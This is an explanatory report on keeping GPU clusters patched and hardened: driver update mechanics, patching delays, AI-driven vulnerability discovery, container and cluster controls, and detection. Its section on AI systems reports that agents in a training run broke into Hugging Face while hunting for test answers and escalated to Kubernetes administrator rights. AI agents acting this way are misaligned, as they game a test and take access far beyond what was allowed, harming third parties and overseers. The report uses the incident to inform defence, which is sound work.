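By default, the operator updates one machine at a time. In NVIDIA's example log, each machine takes about four minutes, so 1,000 machines would take nearly three days even if no jobs delayed the update. The operator also pauses when a quarter of the machines are unavailable. Machines already out of service count towards that limit, so an update can stall on a cluster with many broken machines.

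Since version 26.7.0, the operator can restart its driver container without removing jobs, but according to NVIDIA this works only if the driver's configuration hasn't changed, so the feature doesn't help with a security fix that needs a new driver. AMD's *Driver Upgrade Guide* describes a similar process for AMD GPUs, with an optional restart of the whole machine. AMD's *Known Issues and Limitations* warns that some updates may not finish properly without that restart.

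### Driver branches and CUDA versions

In *Driver Lifecycle*, NVIDIA promises up to one year of fixes for an ordinary production branch and three years for a long-term branch, with security releases about every quarter. Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates* gives an average of two updates a month, counting all kinds.

Framework developers build each release for particular versions of CUDA, and each driver branch supports only some of those versions. The R535 branch supports CUDA 12, for example, so a team that needs a framework built for CUDA 13 has to change drivers. New drivers normally run old CUDA programs, but a team in the middle of a long training run has good reason to test a new driver first, because a small change in speed or numerical results could be expensive.

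A team that stays on an old driver branch eventually stops receiving fixes. According to an NVIDIA support table, support for R570 ended in February 2026 and for R535 in June 2026, while R580 is supported until August 2028. NVIDIA's December bulletin lists fixed versions for R580, R595 and R620 but none for the two expired branches. Anyone still using those will probably have to switch branches to get the fix, which takes more testing than a minor update.

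### Ways to keep jobs running

Rolling updates suit a model server with several copies, because the other copies can answer users while one machine is out of service. In a large training job, the machines constantly exchange results, so stopping one usually stops all of them, and updating them in turn would interrupt the job repeatedly. It is better to save a checkpoint, update every machine at once and restart, although a half-hour stop on 1,000 GPUs would still waste 500 GPU-hours.

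*LiveR* (2026) changes which GPUs a training job uses without restarting its processes. On 32 GPUs, the job paused for less than six seconds, while restarting from a checkpoint took 14 to 23 times as long. The restart therefore took little more than two minutes at most, so a small job gains little from the more complicated method. The benefit could be larger with thousands of GPUs, but the experiment did not test this.

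*Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) lists systems that reduce the pause to under a second for a model with 13 billion parameters. Copying the data then takes most of the time, especially between sites. According to *Foundry* (2026), the checkpoint feature in NVIDIA's driver doesn't support memory shared between processes, so operators can't directly use it for a model that runs across several GPUs.

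| Method | Interruption | Best use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling update | Minutes per machine, plus any wait for jobs | Servers with several copies | Repeatedly stops a large training job |
| Checkpoint and restart | About two minutes or less on 32 GPUs, plus the update itself | Planned updates to training machines | Every GPU in the job sits idle |
| Live reconfiguration or migration | Under a second to tens of seconds | Jobs with spare machines available | Little evidence from very large jobs |

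Migrating a whole virtual machine helps a cloud provider update the host underneath it, but doesn't update a driver inside the guest.

### How long operators take to patch

The best figures on patching delays cover computers in general, not GPU machines. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

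The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion anonymised records. In Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. This is plausible, since the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced roughly 50 percent more critical flaws than a year earlier. Attackers' use of AI probably doesn't explain the longer delay in patching, because the data predate the rapid growth in that use, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

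*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on GPU clouds. "Neoclouds" are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The paper reports tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July. Only a handful of providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and the others mostly patched monthly or less often. One provider's shared cluster ran software more than two years out of date.

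The 2025 escape through NVIDIA's container toolkit still worked at several providers at least eight months after the fix. At those providers, a virtual machine separated the container from the physical host. The researchers gained root in the virtual machine and did not try to go further.

The rest of the industry may be slower, because these providers were not a random sample. They knew the researchers would publish a rating, which gave them a strong incentive to prepare their clusters. A year earlier, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) found in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* that some providers were hurrying to patch critical flaws they had just learned about from the testers.

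### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

Developers and attackers both use AI to look for flaws. Wiz's Shriki and a colleague found the LiteLLM flaws by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search the gateway for places where a user's input could run as code. Attackers later exploited one of those flaws.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that new disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, adds that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to allow remote code execution.

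Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to fast attacks on flaws that vendors had already patched. A patch shows what the developers changed, which helps attackers locate the flaw. LevelBlue compared two versions of NVIDIA's driver in this way, but such comparisons are slow to do by hand. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework built to analyse patches and produce exploits.

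An attacker may not need the patch to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before its fix was public, when the developer knew only roughly what the flaw involved.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack on print-management software in which one person directed a few hundred agents. The agents used two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in less than four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations. The article appeared on the site of a venture capital firm, which may benefit from alarm about AI attacks, but the count came from GreyNoise's own investigation.

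AI agents have also escalated privileges on AI infrastructure without anyone directing them to attack it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI training run broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents first ran code on a machine that processes datasets. About 13 hours later, they had administrator permissions on several Kubernetes clusters.

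Nanos and colleagues also provide the best evidence against a sudden change. They counted CVEs in NVIDIA's driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and found no clear effect of AI. However, they published in August, a month before NVIDIA's bulletin with 98 driver flaws. They suggest CVE counts may lag behind discovery because human reviewers can't keep up with the reports.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more time

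Defenders may gain more from AI than attackers in the long run, because developers can use it to remove flaws before releasing a program. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects this for Google Cloud's customers but calls the transition "a critical window of risk".

AI currently helps attackers more than defenders in the period between a vulnerability's disclosure and its patching. It can reduce the time needed to write an exploit from days to hours, but administrators still have to wait for training jobs to finish before they can replace the GPU driver. GPU clusters are therefore likely to be worse off than systems that can restart at any time.

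Advance notice can give operators some of that time back. Nanos and colleagues recommend that GPU clouds join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which tells members about flaws before they are made public. The programme may be becoming less useful, though. The researchers quote Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, as saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", since other people can find them with the same models. Operators can also apply a temporary workaround, such as disabling the toolkit's compatibility hook, and schedule the full update for later.

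### Controls inside the container

Running a process without root is one of the simplest precautions, and it leaves an intruder with fewer ways to attack the machine. But many container images are designed to run as root, so someone has to rebuild them. Kubernetes' *Non-root Containers And Devices* (2021) explains that non-root containers can also have trouble using accelerators, because the process may lack permission to open the device file. Removing root doesn't protect data that the process can already read, or prevent attacks on driver flaws that an ordinary user can exploit.

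User namespaces let a process run as root inside its container with only an ordinary user's permissions on the host. Kubernetes' *KEP-127* proposes them partly as protection against unknown flaws in the kernel and container software. They could have greatly weakened the 2025 toolkit escape, because the hijacked hook would have run without root permissions on the host.

GPU containers often can't use user namespaces. NVIDIA's notes for GPU Operator 26.3.1 list the feature as unsupported because a hook can't read a file it needs, so the container doesn't start. The notes for the next three releases don't list a fix.

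A system-call filter limits which requests a container can make to the kernel. Administrators have to test it with each application, and it can break debuggers and profilers. It is a poor defence against driver flaws because GPU programs send most of their requests through one general-purpose system call. The filter can't read the data structure that holds the details of each request, so it has to let nearly all of these requests through. gVisor can inspect those details.

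Administrators can block all of a container's access to the driver by giving it no GPU device files. Jobs that only prepare data lose little from this, but jobs that need a GPU remain exposed. Administrators also need to check the setting after updates. A bug in the GPU Operator, fixed in version 26.3.3, gave GPU containers access to every high-speed network device on their machine.

### Controls on the cluster

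An admission rule makes Kubernetes reject a container before it starts, for example if its image comes from an unapproved source or it would run with root's permissions on the machine. Nanos and colleagues report that Hugging Face had no rule against privileged containers on the cluster the agents attacked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company added stricter rules afterwards.

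Requiring approval for container images slows researchers who want to try new software. The GPU driver container also needs high privileges, so administrators have to make exceptions for it and prevent their misuse. Admission rules can't detect unknown flaws in approved images.

Network rules can keep outsiders away from internal ports, such as those of Ray and LMCache. The safest approach is to block all connections between containers and then allow only the necessary ones. This takes time because distributed jobs use many ports. These rules can't stop a malicious request to a port that has to stay open.

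The fast networks between GPU machines need separate protection. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues could see 532 machine names and endpoints, including other customers', because the provider had left a default network key active.

Some providers enforce network rules on a small computer built into the network card. In NVIDIA's default mode, the machine's administrator can access that computer, and customers who rent a whole machine are usually its administrators. A customer could therefore tamper with the rules meant to contain them, and the changes would survive even if the provider reinstalled the machine's operating system for the next customer.

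Narrow, short-lived identities limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential, and for how long. Someone has to define the permissions for each kind of job, and a job that runs for weeks needs a reliable way to renew its credentials. An attacker still inside the job can also use each new credential, so a short lifetime helps mainly against tokens copied elsewhere.

### Five cases compared

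The table shows how these controls apply to five of the published flaws, assuming the operator had not yet installed a fix. The driver flaw is CVE-2026-65152, from December 2026.

| Case | Control most likely to help | Where it breaks the chain | Controls that would not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton's shared memory | Network rules | Before a stranger's first request, but not for permitted clients | A process without root, which only limits the damage |
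| OpenShift AI's role binding | Permission to create jobs only in a team's own namespace | When the attacker submits a job to a management namespace | System-call filters, device-file limits |
| Vertex AI's training identity | A custom service account with narrow access | After the attacker obtains the token, which then opens little | A process without root, since any process can request the token |
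| Toolkit escape of 2025 | Admission rules for images | Before the malicious container starts | A process without root, since the hook runs outside the container's restrictions |
| Driver flaw | No device files for jobs that don't need a GPU | Before the attacker can reach the driver, but only in those jobs | User namespaces, system-call filters, narrow identities |

Narrow permissions would have been the most worthwhile measure in the OpenShift AI and Vertex AI cases, because they need no new software and don't slow the GPU.

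None of these controls reliably stops a malicious GPU job from exploiting a driver flaw. The operator has to update the driver. Until then, running the job in a virtual machine with its own GPU can prevent damage to other customers.

### Official guidance

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on deploying AI systems securely. It recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, allowing only approved network connections, and following hardware makers' security notices, including those for GPUs.

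The NSA and CISA's guide to hardening Kubernetes, last revised in 2022, covers most of the controls above, including running containers without root, network separation and narrow roles. NIST's 2017 container guide advises operators to let containers share a kernel only if they have a similar purpose and sensitivity.

This guidance is sound but mostly general, and all of it predates the three major toolkit escapes. For a provider that runs strangers' code, hardened containers and virtual machines are much less interchangeable than the 2024 advice might suggest. NIST's rule about sharing a kernel is the most useful here, because a driver flaw can expose every container on that kernel.

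### Signs of an escalation

A service account normally makes the same few kinds of request, so unusual ones are a good warning sign. A notebook's account has little reason to create a job in a management namespace, and a training job's token should not be used from an unfamiliar network address. Kubernetes and cloud audit logs can record both. An attacker who uses a token inside its usual job and for its usual purpose is much harder to notice.

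New privileged containers should also trigger an immediate alert. GPU clusters run a few of them legitimately, so the alert should exclude a short list of expected ones. Elastic, which sells detection software, argues that its existing rules cover each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion. It made this claim after Hugging Face had published a detailed reconstruction, so the claim is weak evidence that the rules would have caught the attack at the time.

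Alerts also have to reach someone quickly. The agents gained administrator permissions on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

GPU memory-error counters can reveal a Rowhammer attack. Many operators already collect them to find faulty cards, so an administrator could easily mistake an attack for a hardware fault and replace the card, leaving the attacker free to continue on another. Checking whether the errors follow one user's jobs from card to card helps distinguish an attack from a fault.

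NVIDIA made that check easier in GPU Operator 26.3.2, which can attach a container group's identity to each GPU measurement. To do so, it gives the monitoring software's service account permission to read the details of every container group in the cluster. An attacker who took over the monitoring software could use that permission to see what other teams are running.

Poorly protected monitoring can expose much more. Nanos and colleagues found that one provider's customer dashboard used a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, including those of banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.
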